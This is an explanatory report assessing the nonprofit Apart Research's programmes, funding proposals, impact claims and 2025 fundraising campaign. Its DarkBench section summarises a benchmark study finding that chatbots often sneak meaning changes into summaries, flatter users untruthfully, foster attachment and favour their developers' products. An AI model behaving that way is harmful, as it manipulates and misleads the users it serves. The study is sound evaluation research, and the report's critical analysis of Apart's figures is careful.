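# Apart Research's impact reports and how they were received

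## Apart's programmes and its record for 2022 and 2023

Apart Research is a nonprofit that trains people to do research in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Esben Kran and others founded it in 2022. Its stated aim is to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It works mostly online, through weekend research events and longer part-time fellowships. Much of this work is field-building, in which Apart helps newcomers produce a first piece of research in the hope that they will stay in the field.

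Field-building is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what participants would have done without the programme. An organisation can easily count the people who come to its events, but a donor wants to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what those people went on to do and what they would have done otherwise.

### From Sprint to Fellowship

People enter Apart's programmes through a Sprint, a weekend research hackathon that anyone may join. Early Sprints were called Alignment Jams. Teams work online or at a local site, often a university, on a theme such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. At the end of the weekend they submit a report, which also serves as their application to the later stages. Apart Research says on its fellowships web page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, that it usually invites the top 5 to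 20% of projects to the next stage, the Studio, and that about 40% of Studio participants advance to the Fellowship.

Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, a guide for new participants, divides the Studio into about two weeks of turning the hackathon report into something fit to share, such as a blog post, and about four weeks of writing a research proposal, which can double as a grant application. Teams with the best proposals may then enter the Fellowship, where they spend three to six months carrying out the research and writing a paper with help from a project manager. The work is remote and part-time, at least ten hours a week. Fellows get computing credits and conference travel but, by default, no stipend. Multiplying Apart's two percentages gives 2 to 8 of every hundred Sprint projects reaching the Fellowship, assuming that teams stay together. In its funding post of November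 2025, Apart described parting with people after a Sprint or a Studio as a feature of the design, because it leaves more support for the strongest teams.

Until Apart added the Studio in late 2024, promising teams went straight from a Sprint into what was then the Apart Lab Fellowship.

### The public record

Four kinds of document cover Apart's results: posts on single hackathons, funding proposals, a 2025 impact report and a web page of running totals. The posts are modest and concrete. One by Apart Research, on a December 2022 hackathon about AI testing, reports 34 participants and 11 projects and describes the winning entries.

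Apart seems to have produced no annual review. Kran posted regularly to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, between April 2022 and June 2024, but the posts are mostly hackathon invitations, hackathon results and announcements of new projects. Apart's newsletter ran to 31 issues, according to *Apart Research*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, and the issues shown there cover new papers and hackathon projects. The closest thing to a yearly account is therefore a pair of funding proposals, which are written to persuade.

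### The proposal for the first half of 2024

Apart posted both proposals on Manifund, a website where projects ask for money and donors comment in public. In the fuller one, which concerns the first half of 2024, Apart reported 19 Sprints since November 2022, with 1,248 participants and 209 submitted projects. Seventeen of those Sprints were in 2023. The Fellowship had taken 24 people, of whom 10 had finished their research and two were on track for research posts at Oxford University.

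Apart did not define "participant" or say whether someone who came to three Sprints counts once or three times. Its totals work out at six participants per project, while the AI testing hackathon had about three. For a Sprint on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, Apart reported more than 150 signups and 21 submissions, or about seven signups per project. The participant total therefore looks closer to a count of signups than to a count of people who submitted something.

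Apart wanted 30 fellows and 1,000 new Sprint participants over the next six months, half the time the first 1,000 participants had taken. Keeping the organisation going would cost $164,000: $105,000 for salaries, $33,000 for operations and administration, and $26,000 for research costs such as computing and conference travel. Another $84,000 would pay for growth: $44,000 for two more full-time staff, $30,000 for stipends of $1,000 per fellow, and $10,000 for 200 hours of senior mentors' time. If Apart raised less than the full $248,000, it would cover the running costs first.

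The proposal contains two counts of papers. Near the top, Apart wrote that fellows had three publications accepted and five under review. Further down, it wrote that fellows had published six papers in 2023, three of them at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and in workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Both counts can be right if "published" includes preprints, which researchers often post online while a paper is still under review. Three of the five papers under review would then make up the six. But Apart did not explain the difference, and a donor who remembered six papers would be remembering twice as many as reviewers had accepted. Elsewhere, Apart called the three accepted papers "conference papers", although some of them were workshop papers, which usually face a lighter review.

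Apart listed "secured impactful research roles" among the benefits of the Fellowship, and gave as its example two fellows who had not yet secured roles but were on track to.

### What the survey figures measure

Apart Research also gave its Sprints an average "net promoter score" of 8.6 out of 10. This is the name of a standard measure in market research, and the real thing does not run from 0 to 10. The surveyor asks people how likely they are to recommend a product or an event, on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorts the answers. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and everyone from 0 to 6 is a detractor. Then:

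net promoter score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

A net promoter score lies between −100 and +100. A true score of 8.6 would be mediocre, since promoters would barely outnumber detractors. Apart's figure seems instead to be the average of the answers, because Apart gives it "out of 10" and describes it as indicating how likely participants were to recommend the event.

The true net promoter score cannot be calculated from an average. If seven of ten people answer 8 and three answer 10, the average is 8.6 and the net promoter score is +30. If nine answer 9 and one answers 5, the average is still 8.6, but the score is +80. The lowest score possible with an average of 8.6 is +30, so the wrong label did not make Apart's result look better. The people who answered were clearly pleased with their weekend.

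A more important claim is that Sprints move people towards careers in AI safety. Apart put this self-reported shift at 9.15 percentage points. Its earlier proposal, from 2023, which asked for $50,000 to pay for a programme manager, prizes and other costs of further hackathons, gave a 9.15% increase in the probability of such a career. The two phrasings can mean quite different things: for someone who starts at 20%, a rise of 9.15 percentage points leads to about 29%, while a relative increase of 9.15% leads to just under 22%. Apart probably meant percentage points both times. Oddly, the figure was the same in both proposals, although the totals grew from 13 hackathons and over 900 participants to 19 and 1,248, and the recommendation average slipped from 8.7 to 8.6. Presumably Apart carried the career figure over from an older survey.

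The 9.15-point shift also cannot serve as a forecast. Across 1,248 participants, it would mean about 114 additional careers in AI safety, but Apart could name only a handful of people who had found jobs. The comparison is a little unfair, because careers take years and Apart was not following most of these people. Still, what people say about their future after an exciting weekend is weak evidence of what they will be doing two years later.

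In its remaining figure, Apart reported that 80% of participants valued the Sprint at two to ten times, or more, what they would otherwise have done with the time. This at least includes a counterfactual, but participants supplied both sides of the comparison themselves. The band also starts at two times and has no upper limit, so the figure doesn't show whether most answers were at the low end.

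Apart did not give the number of respondents, a response rate or a comparison group for any of these measures. Response rates matter because satisfied participants are more likely to answer a survey. At the Bogotá site of a later Sprint, 33 people came on the first day and 16 answered Apart's survey afterwards, according to *Running the Bogotá hub*, the local organiser's account. If response rates for the earlier surveys were similar, the averages cover only about half of the participants.

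### Would it have happened anyway?

The donors to the 2023 proposal relied largely on experience and reputation. Renan Araujo had run a Sprint on AI governance for about 30 people at Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian university students. Araujo wrote that Apart had taken on thinking up good questions and finding speakers and mentors, the work that had put the camp off running a hackathon. One former camp member, who had drifted away from AI governance, led a team at the Sprint and used the project to get into another fellowship. Araujo capped the donation at $5,000, was less sure about the quality of the research, and wondered whether Apart put too much weight on publishing it. A second donor, Yashvardhan Sharma, mostly deferred to Araujo's testimony and suggested that Apart track its participants' careers. Kran replied in the comments that people had gone on to jobs at Apart, Oxford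 and ARC Evals, an AI evaluation group now called METR, but that the team had lacked the capacity to follow everyone.

A commenter on the 2024 proposal asked harder questions. Apart's reply quotes them without naming the person who wrote them.

Apart Research said other people had not yet funded this work because, for much of 2023, it had two full-time staff with no capacity for fundraising. By then it had the equivalent of four, it said. This explanation is believable, and Apart did already have some outside money, including sponsorships of $1,000 to $20,000 for particular projects.

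Apart replied that it had been careful not to overstate its case in the application and that all the numbers were correct. The numbers may be correct, but the application loosely used the terms "published", "secured" and "net promoter score" to describe them.

The commenter also wondered whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Apart answered that Sprints bring it into contact with a very large number of people, among whom it can find talent that other funders would overlook. This is a reasonable argument for an open hackathon, but Araujo's story only partly supports it, because the person the Brazilian Sprint brought back had already attended an AI safety camp.

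The commenter then asked what they thought might be the biggest question. If someone takes part in a hackathon or fellowship and later gets a research position in an Oxford lab, how could anyone know that they would not have found something equally impressive without Apart? Apart Research replied that a paper at a peer-reviewed venue, especially as first author, will often be critical to the careers of the people it serves, and that they are less likely to turn a hackathon project into such a paper without its support. Elsewhere in the reply, it called such a paper close to a necessity for most research careers.

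The argument is easier to test when written as a product. If Apart helps careers only by way of papers, then:

gain in the chance of a research job = (gain in the chance of a paper from having Apart's support) × (gain in the chance of a job from having a paper)

As a hypothetical example, if Apart's support raises the chance of a paper from 30% to 70%, and a paper raises the chance of a research job from 20% to 50%, then the support raises the chance of a research job by 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. The gain would be close to zero if Apart's support had almost no effect on the chance of a paper, or if a paper had almost no effect on the chance of a job.

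As evidence of a paper's value, Apart reported that fellows had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Fellowship project, and that one interviewer had called the programme a strong part of the applicant's résumé. This makes it likely that the project helped, but it falls far short of showing that a paper is necessary, because it leaves out everyone who got a research job without a paper and everyone who had a paper but got no interview. In the November 2025 post, Apart credited Sami Jawhar's job at METR largely to a hackathon project, which is a counterexample of sorts.

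Apart conceded that it is harder to find evidence that fellows could not have written their papers alone. It relied on what the fellows believed. Some had good reason to believe they needed Apart's help, such as the undergraduate who described how Apart had helped turn a rough hackathon submission into a conference paper. But Apart picks its fellows for the promise they show in a Sprint, and the most promising teams are also the most likely to have published without help. Ten finished projects out of 24 fellows is a decent rate for part-time volunteers, but there is no comparison to show how many would have finished on their own.

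Apart was not unusual in this. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 such programmes, including Apart's, and found that none had published a comparison group and only two had given a response rate. By the paper's reasoning, a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Apart's two steps address only the first condition. Thomas-Walters also discussed a survey by MATS, a larger mentored research programme, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The point applies with some force to Apart, which was still raising money for fellows' stipends in 2024.

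Several people who commented on the audit replied that speed also matters, and that a programme that gets someone into safety work a year early has had an effect even if that person would have got there eventually. Apart's claim can be read this way, since it said that aspiring researchers would be much less likely to publish "on the same swift time scale" alone. Supporting that claim would require figures on how long people take with and without the Fellowship, and the proposal has none. Its list of ways the project might fail, which ranges from publishing dangerous findings to choosing the wrong fellows, also leaves out the possibility that the fellows would have done just as well without it.

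Apart could have tested its fellowship's effect inexpensively. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing the people a programme admits with those who narrowly miss the cut, using data on jobs and publications that is mostly public. Apart chose fellows based on their Sprint projects, so it already knew which teams had come close. One commenter objected that such a comparison covers only marginal candidates, when a few outstanding people may account for most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people need a programme least. The small size of the groups is a harder problem to solve. With 24 fellows, a comparison could have detected only a very large effect, which is why Thomas-Walters would pool data from several programmes.

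## The 2025 impact report and the fundraising campaign

By the spring of 2025, Apart Research was running short of money and appealed to the public for funding. In May and June it posted a new proposal on Manifund, set up a donation page and published Impact Report V1.0, a summary of its results since its founding. In the proposal, Apart reported 22 peer-reviewed papers, more than 3,500 participants in 42 Sprints, 105 fellows, 40 people in the Studio since December 2024, and 26 placements at more than 20 organisations.

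Since the early 2024 proposal, the number of Sprints had roughly doubled and the number of fellows had more than quadrupled. The count of placements was new, and Apart seems to have added it during the campaign. An earlier version of the proposal, from when Apart had raised only $346 on Manifund, names a few employers but gives no total, and it also lacks the list of prices discussed below.

### How Apart counted its results

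Kran described some of the work behind the impact report in an answer to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), a question on the EA Forum. Kran said Apart had refined and re-run parts of its "impact evaluation pipeline" since the report came out. Kran listed some of the newer results but did not explain who looked for placements, what counted as one, or whether anyone outside Apart checked them. After the campaign, Apart told a donor that it was "deploying learnings from our impact evaluations" but did not say what it had learned.

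Kran listed about 60 bodies, "excluding universities", that had cited Apart's research. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also the games company Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. Meta appears under three names and Alibaba under two, and the Indian Institute of Technology and a laboratory at MIT appear despite the exclusion. Apart probably collected the affiliations of citing authors automatically and did little to clean up the list. If so, an entry shows only that someone at the organisation cited an Apart paper, perhaps in passing.

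Kran's list of job placements is more informative. It includes METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, several smaller organisations, and four posts at Martian, an AI company that was building a new interpretability team. It also includes the co-founder of an unnamed start-up, so founding an organisation counts as a placement. Kran sensibly listed places on training programmes such as MATS separately, since another course is not a job. But Apart did not say in the proposal whether all 26 of its placements were jobs.

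It also did not say how many people the 26 were drawn from. Twenty-six is a quarter of the 105 fellows but less than 1% of the 3,500 Sprint participants, and the placements came from both groups, so dividing 26 by 105 overstates the Fellowship's success rate. The proposal's main success story is about an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR "largely because of our event", a Sprint in March 2024, and worked on a project in Apart's lab shortly afterwards. The description fits Sami Jawhar, whom Apart later named.

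Kran also wrote that Apart had been surprised by how much anecdotes matter to funders and had included too few in its applications. He counted 36 testimonials on the campaign's donation page, 11 messages from donors and 17 comments on Manifund. In the Manifund comments, Lucie Philippon wrote that hackathon reports had been her first publications, and Eitan Sprejer wrote that a weekend project gives people something to show when they apply for research internships. Jeremias Ferrao credited the Sprints and the Fellowship with a first publication, at a conference workshop.

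These accounts support Apart's explanation of how it helps people, since several participants described much the same route from a weekend project to a first credential. They don't show how common that route is, because someone who enjoyed a Sprint and then went back to an unrelated job had little reason to write in.

### The budget and the milestones

Apart warned at the top of the proposal, "Without immediate funding, this momentum will stop in June 2025." Its existing funding ran out that month. Over the previous 12 months, Apart had raised about $680,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. It now asked for $954,800 for the next 12 months, about 40% more.

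Apart budgeted $691,200 for the salaries of eight full-time staff, or $86,400 each. It set aside $102,000 for travel and conferences and $54,000 for direct programme expenses, such as research software and fellows' conference attendance. Another $60,000 would cover subscriptions, office rent and other overheads. The last $47,600 would go to Ashgro, Apart's fiscal sponsor, which handles its accounts and legal support and lets it operate as a nonprofit. Donors would mainly be paying for the people who organise Sprints and manage research projects. This is reasonable for a programme whose main service is supervision, but very little of a donation would reach fellows as cash.

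Apart divided the total into four milestones. The second column below shows how many months of the full budget each would cover, at about $79,600 a month.

| Milestone | Months of full budget | What Apart said it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 1.5 | Keeping its position in the field and its work on automated tools, with cuts to staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | 3 | Research and events for three months |
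| $477,400 | 6 | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | 12 | Research and events into 2026 |

By July 2025 Apart had raised $619,921, including money from outside Manifund, according to its donation page. This passed the first three milestones but was about $335,000 short of the fourth. At the planned rate of spending, the money would last nearly eight months, or into early 2026 counting from July. Apart had not raised the full year's budget it had asked for.

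The milestones were not binding. On Manifund, a project receives its pledges once the site approves the project and the pledges pass a minimum that the project sets. Apart had set its minimum at $10,000, which would have paid for about four days of the full programme. Donors had no way to make their pledges conditional on Apart being able to keep its research and events going.

### What a donation would buy

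In the final version of the proposal, Apart told donors that $100,000 would enable four peer-reviewed papers, $50,000 would enable three Sprints, $5,000 would support one fellow, and $200 would let three people take part in a hackathon.

The two Sprint prices are inconsistent given the size of Apart's events. Three Sprints for $50,000 is about $16,700 per Sprint, and three participants for $200 is about $67 per person. Both can be average costs only if a Sprint has about 250 participants. Apart's record of 3,500 participants in 42 Sprints gives an average of 83, and at that size $200 paid for about one participant, not the three Apart had promised. The Sprints held since the early 2024 proposal were larger, at around 98 participants each, but this only lowers the cost to about $170 per participant.

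There is a charitable explanation, which turns on the difference between average and marginal cost. The average cost is the total divided by the number of participants. The marginal cost is what one more participant adds to the total. An online hackathon needs organisers, speakers and judges however many people come, so one more participant adds little:

cost of a Sprint = fixed cost + (marginal cost × number of participants)

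If the marginal cost is $67 per person and an average Sprint of 83 people costs $16,700, the fixed cost would be about $11,100 and both of Apart's prices would be correct. Apart did not say that it was mixing the two kinds of cost, but when it published a new price list in November 2025, it explained that the new prices were averages and that adding people to existing groups cost much less.

Even on this reading, $67 was the wrong figure for a donor in June 2025. Marginal cost is the right measure when an event will happen anyway and a donation only makes it bigger. Apart was warning that there would be no events without donations, so donations also had to cover the organisers' salaries and other fixed costs.

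The cost of a paper is also hard to estimate. Four papers for $100,000 is $25,000 each, but Apart planned to publish 10 to 15 papers with its full budget of $954,800, which is about $64,000 to $95,000 each. The higher figures overstate the cost, because the budget also paid for Sprints, the Studio and the training of fellows whose projects never became papers. A fair estimate has to divide the shared costs, and Apart did not say how it had done so.

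Kran wrote in reply to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that most of Apart's working hours went to its lab and research accelerator, and fewer to its hackathons. If half of the budget went to the lab and accelerator, each of the 10 to 15 papers would have cost about $32,000 to $48,000, and "most" implies more than half. Apart also received grants for particular research projects, which may have covered part of the cost of some papers. The $25,000 looks too low to be the full average cost of a paper, but it could be what a paper needed from general donations on top of such grants.

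The prices can also be checked against the whole budget. Apart wanted to support at least 30 fellows at a time. If each stayed six months, that would be 60 fellows a year, or $300,000 at $5,000 each. The same $300,000 would pay for 12 papers at $25,000, which is within the planned range, so the two prices are consistent. Apart had averaged about 17 Sprints a year, which would cost another $283,000. That leaves $372,000, or 39% of the budget, which would have to cover the Studio, management, fundraising and overheads. Three-month fellowships would account for most of that remainder, but at Apart's prices they would also imply 24 papers a year, many more than it planned.

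None of this makes Apart expensive. It could not control how many papers reviewers accepted, and fellows who publish nothing may still do useful work later. But the list suggested to donors that they could buy results at a fixed price, when most of the money would keep a team of eight employed until it ran out.

### The 22 papers and the ICLR claim

Apart said the 22 papers appeared "in venues like ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML, and ACL". It counted main-conference and workshop papers together, as it had in its 2024 proposal. In its November 2025 post, Apart did separate the two, reporting one new paper at the main NeurIPS conference and four at workshops. If the earlier 22 papers were split similarly, well under half were main-conference papers, but one year at one conference is weak evidence.

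A list of the papers with their venues would have settled the question. Apart Research's web page on its projects, *Impactful AI safety research*, has an index of only 13 titles, published between May 2023 and November 2024, most of them listed without a venue. One is *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, so Apart did not necessarily run every project in the index.

Apart's strongest claim about quality was that two of its papers had received "Oral Spotlights" at ICLR 2025, which it described as the "top 1.8% of accepted papers". At ICLR most accepted papers get a poster, and the organisers choose a small number for a talk, called an oral. ICLR (2025) reported in its fact sheet that it had received 11,603 submissions, accepted 3,704 and selected 213 orals. The two possible percentages are:

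orals as a share of submissions = 213 ÷ 11,603 ≈ 1.8%

orals as a share of accepted papers = 213 ÷ 3,704 ≈ 5.8%

Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, a separate tally, counts slightly more submissions and gives 1.82%. Apart's percentage is therefore right as a share of all submissions. But as Apart worded it, the claim would mean that only about 67 papers were selected as orals, which makes an oral sound about three times as rare as it was. An oral is still a considerable achievement for an organisation of this size.

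The number of orals is less certain. ICLR's website lists one of them, *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues. Apart did not name the other in the proposal, and in November 2025 it mentioned only one ICLR oral. That other oral may have been a talk at an ICLR workshop, in which case the 1.8% figure would not apply to it.

### DarkBench

DarkBench, Apart's leading research example, is good evidence of what the organisation could produce. The project came out of Apart's Sprints. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it money, and Apart paid for the computing. Jawhar, the METR recruit, is one of its authors, so the campaign's main career story and part of its best research result came from the same person. Because the first author is Kran, Apart's co-founder, the paper is weaker evidence of what newcomers can achieve with the usual support than a paper led by a fellow would be.

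In software design, dark patterns are features that steer users into doing something they did not intend, usually for the company's profit. Kran and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots do something similar. They defined six categories, wrote example prompts to provoke each kind of behaviour, and had language models generate more in the same style. After reviewing the results and rewording some, they had 660 prompts.

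They put every prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, which gave 9,240 responses. Three other runs of language models, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged whether each response contained the dark pattern. To check these automatic judges, three people labelled 1,680 examples by hand. The last column of the table compares the human labels with those of the three judges, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

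kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average frequency | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
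| Harmful generation | Producing harmful or dangerous content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting the chatbot as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Untruthfully reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of responses on average across the six categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, and Anthropic's models had the lowest as a group. Kran and colleagues suggested that the rates may reflect a company's values and policies, but also noted that related models share training data and methods.

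The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the 48% figure. The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. One user-retention prompt came from a lonely person who asked the chatbot to be a friend for a while, and a warm reply to that is hard to tell from manipulation. Sneaking, the most frequent category, is also one of the categories on which human and automatic judges agreed least. A second set of results in the paper's appendix has much lower rates, such as 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Anthropic's models still do best.

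The judges were models made by three of the tested companies. Kran and colleagues checked for favouritism and found a possible case, in which the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models. They tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and those instructions can change how a chatbot behaves.

Kran and colleagues wrote in the abstract that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". The experiment measured what the models wrote and provided no evidence of what their developers intended. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant responses, the highest rate of any model, but a chatbot may recommend its maker's product because its training data contained a lot of praise for that product.

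## How outsiders judged Apart in 2025

The campaign surprised even some of Apart's supporters. One, a hackathon participant who had donated about $300 the previous December, asked on the EA Forum why Apart was suddenly so short of money. The donor asked whether it had abruptly lost grants from major funders, why it had no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people before it had the savings to keep paying them. The donor added that these were not criticisms, and that donors needed more context to work out how to help.

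Kran replied that no funder had withdrawn. Apart had done better than planned with its previous grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so it was confident of getting another, but the fund turned it down. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped for. Foundations and companies were generous with grants for particular research projects, Kran wrote, but an organisation cannot spend such restricted grants on its hackathons or general staff. Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were essentially the only sources of money for the running costs of field-building. Funders had also been slow to answer, which left Apart little time to find money elsewhere.

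Kran conceded that Apart had grown too confidently. Kran said it had extrapolated from its 2022–2024 funding and assumed that money for AI safety would keep rising as AI advanced, and that it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Kran defended the growth by saying the budget had risen by no more than 50% in a year, but the growth looks steeper over a slightly longer period. The running costs in the early 2024 proposal come to $328,000 a year, about a third of the 2025 budget, and the staff had since doubled. In an appeal later in 2024, Apart had cited the Fellowship's growth from 17 to 35 fellows in two quarters as a reason to donate.

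Kran's other regrets were about communication. Apart's leaders had spent too little time in San Francisco and London, where they could have met funders, so they tended to hear a funder's doubts only after the funder had made a decision. They had also told too few people outside their own circle about Apart's results. After listing seven things Apart could have done differently, Kran concluded that "we've acted as well as we could". This is hard to reconcile with the list, unless Kran meant that the mistakes were visible only in hindsight.

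Kran did not directly answer the question about reserves. He observed that other AI safety organisations also depend on a few funders and could lose their funding suddenly, but that is a reason to hold a reserve. Three months of the 2025 budget would have been about $239,000, or 35% of what Apart had raised the previous year. Apart could hardly have saved that much while growing, so in choosing to hire quickly it probably also chose not to build a reserve.

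### What the funders decided

According to Kran, Apart's application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF investigator had handled, and the fund rejected it only because the request was too large when the fund was short of money. Neither the LTFF nor Open Philanthropy seems to have given its own account in public. Kran's version of the LTFF decision is plausible. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, an appeal for the fund, describes helping talented people move into work on existential risks as part of the fund's purpose, and links to examples of grants the fund had narrowly rejected. Apart's work was clearly within that purpose. But Apart had eight staff, and the LTFF may have liked its work and still thought that many small grants to individuals were a better use of the same money.

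Open Philanthropy's reasons are less clear. One commenter on the forum wondered whether Apart was in the same position as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had run out of money. The commenter said, noting that this was unconfirmed, that Open Philanthropy had pulled its support from the Center and other funders had followed. Another replied that several funders willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the Center and decided against it for their own reasons. The second commenter knew nothing about Apart's case. A third guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted to move money from early-career training to more experienced people. Kran answered that Open Philanthropy had not pulled any support from Apart and had made a few smaller grants that were pivotal for it. Kran found its reluctance to pay for growth "somewhat hard to decipher".

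The amounts of most grants are hard to establish. Kran put Apart's grants for general support at between $90,000 and $400,000 each, without saying which funder gave what. Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl*, a database entry, records $59,000 from ACX Grants, the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten. The grant was probably a response to the early 2024 proposal, because the entry mentions goals for the first half of that year and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) told winners that Manifund would handle the payments. If so, it covered 36% of the running costs Apart had asked for.

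Kran also argued that people in AI safety read too much into a funder's lack of enthusiasm. Early investors passed on Airbnb, and 40 of 60 passed on Amazon. Funders repeatedly rejected grant applications by Katalin Karikó, the biochemist whose work led to mRNA vaccines. These examples show that funders reject some excellent projects, which nobody disputes. They leave out the poor projects that funders also rejected, and nobody remembers those. The evidence in a rejection depends on both:

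odds that a project is good, after a rejection = odds before × (share of good projects rejected ÷ share of poor projects rejected)

Suppose funders reject 60% of good projects and 90% of poor ones. A project with a 50% chance of being good would then have a 40% chance after one rejection, and about 31% after two if the second funder decided independently. Funders talk to one another, so a second rejection is usually weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. Amazon is also an odd example for Kran's purpose, since on these numbers a third of the investors said yes.

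Kran's complaint about thin reviews was stronger. If a funder decides from a 200-word answer, it will reject good and poor projects at similar rates, and other donors can learn little from its rejections. Kran said grantmakers had been "quite excited" whenever they talked to Apart for longer. That would support the complaint if some of those conversations had led to larger grants, but Kran gave no examples.

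### Three descriptions that Kran rejected

Kran thought that Apart suffered from an outdated reputation, and corrected three versions of it.

Kran disputed the idea that Apart was a pipeline for undergraduates, partly in reply to a commenter called Mathias. Kran wrote that most Sprint participants were graduate students or further on, and estimated from memory that 30 to 40% were technical people in mid-career. Kran also said that Apart's impact came mostly from people near this mid-career group, but gave no numbers to show whether the group gained more than other participants. There are individual examples, such as Helios, an embedded software engineer who commented on Manifund. In eight months, Helios went from writing Linux drivers to co-authoring an interpretability paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with teammates, computing and travel money that came through Apart.

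Kran disputed the view that Apart "just does hackathons" by pointing to the hours staff spent on the lab and to the 9 to 15 Apart researchers who had attended each of the latest three big machine-learning conferences. This is fair, although attendance measures activity and the papers are better evidence.

Kran also denied that Apart concentrated on interpretability. Many early papers were on that subject because of a former research director's interests. But Apart's first work in 2022 was on the psychology of language models, and by 2025 it had moved towards dark patterns and the science of evaluating AI systems. Kran wrote that Apart deliberately chose neglected topics and lost some attention and funding as a result.

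Apart's most popular posts on LessWrong explain the interpretability label. The forum's tag page for Apart Research lists 40 posts from September 2022 to October 2025, and the four with the most points are all about interpretability. The top one, from February 2023, is about a single neuron that helps the language model GPT-2 choose "an" over "a". It has 143 points and 23 comments, more than a quarter of all the comments on the 40 posts. The five posts whose titles announce hackathon results got one comment in total, and 22 of the 40 posts got none. A post on 3CB, a newer Apart project that benchmarks the hacking abilities of AI agents, got nine points.

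LessWrong readers seem to have judged Apart's projects one at a time and said little about Apart itself. None of the posts on the tag page is an assessment of the organisation. The nearest is *College Technical AI Safety Hackathon Retrospective*, in which organisers at Georgia Tech reviewed their own event and guessed that a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid submissions. The tag page is an imperfect sample, because most of its posts come from people connected with Apart and it would not include critical remarks made in threads about other topics. Still, Apart's hackathon reports got almost no replies on the field's main forum, so it was missing an easy source of criticism.

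### The participants on Manifund

An early copy of Apart Research's Manifund proposal has 13 comments, all favourable. Ten of the commenters said they had taken part or benefited personally, and the other three (Devina Jain, Eitan Sprejer and Auguste Baum) did not state a connection. Jord Nguyen, who praised the hackathons, is probably the Nguyen who wrote DarkBench with Kran.

They valued access most. Felix Michalak complained of elitism in AI safety and called Apart the only organisation that would support almost anyone with a serious interest, whatever their qualifications. Abby Lupi, who has no graduate degree, had thought contributing to research was out of reach. Mindy Ng came from industry and had been through the hackathon, the Studio and the Fellowship. Jain believed no other organisation did what Apart does.

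Their donations were small. Apart Research's page shows ten offers of between $10 and $60, totalling the $346 that the EA Forum author had noticed. Eight of the ten donors had also left comments. The same author pointed out that Manifund campaigns often attract $1,000 to $2,000 from regrantors, who receive a budget from the site to donate. Students and career changers cannot be expected to pay for a staff of eight, so the sums are weak evidence of how much they valued Apart. But they do show why praise could not replace a large funder.

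### Segerie's 0.6 careers per hackathon

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who pledged $10, wrote in a comment that each Apart hackathon in Paris had enabled the long-term careers of 0.6 people in AI safety. Segerie directs CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and had earlier hosted Apart hackathons there as head of the AI safety unit at EffiSciences, a French nonprofit. Segerie had also organised hackathons without Apart and found Apart's format "vastly more effective" for the effort involved.

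The table Segerie referred to is almost certainly the one that Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* in June 2023, since the comment explains it in nearly the same words. For each of their programmes, they estimated a "counterfactual full-time equivalent", the amount of full-time work on AI safety that people would do in the coming months only because of the programme. They then divided by the number of events. Two runs of ML4Good, their ten-day bootcamp, came to 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. EffiSciences had hosted four Apart hackathons, so 0.6 per event implies about 2.4 in total.

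Dana and colleagues measured full-time equivalents rather than careers in the usual sense. They counted people who were studying, writing blog posts, teaching courses or doing internships, and their 43 highly engaged people added up to 23 full-time equivalents, or roughly half-time each. At that rate, 2.4 would be four or five people working about half-time on AI safety. The estimate was also a forecast for the following months. Segerie may have kept in touch with these people and seen them stay, but the comment presents a 2023 forecast as a result about long-term careers.

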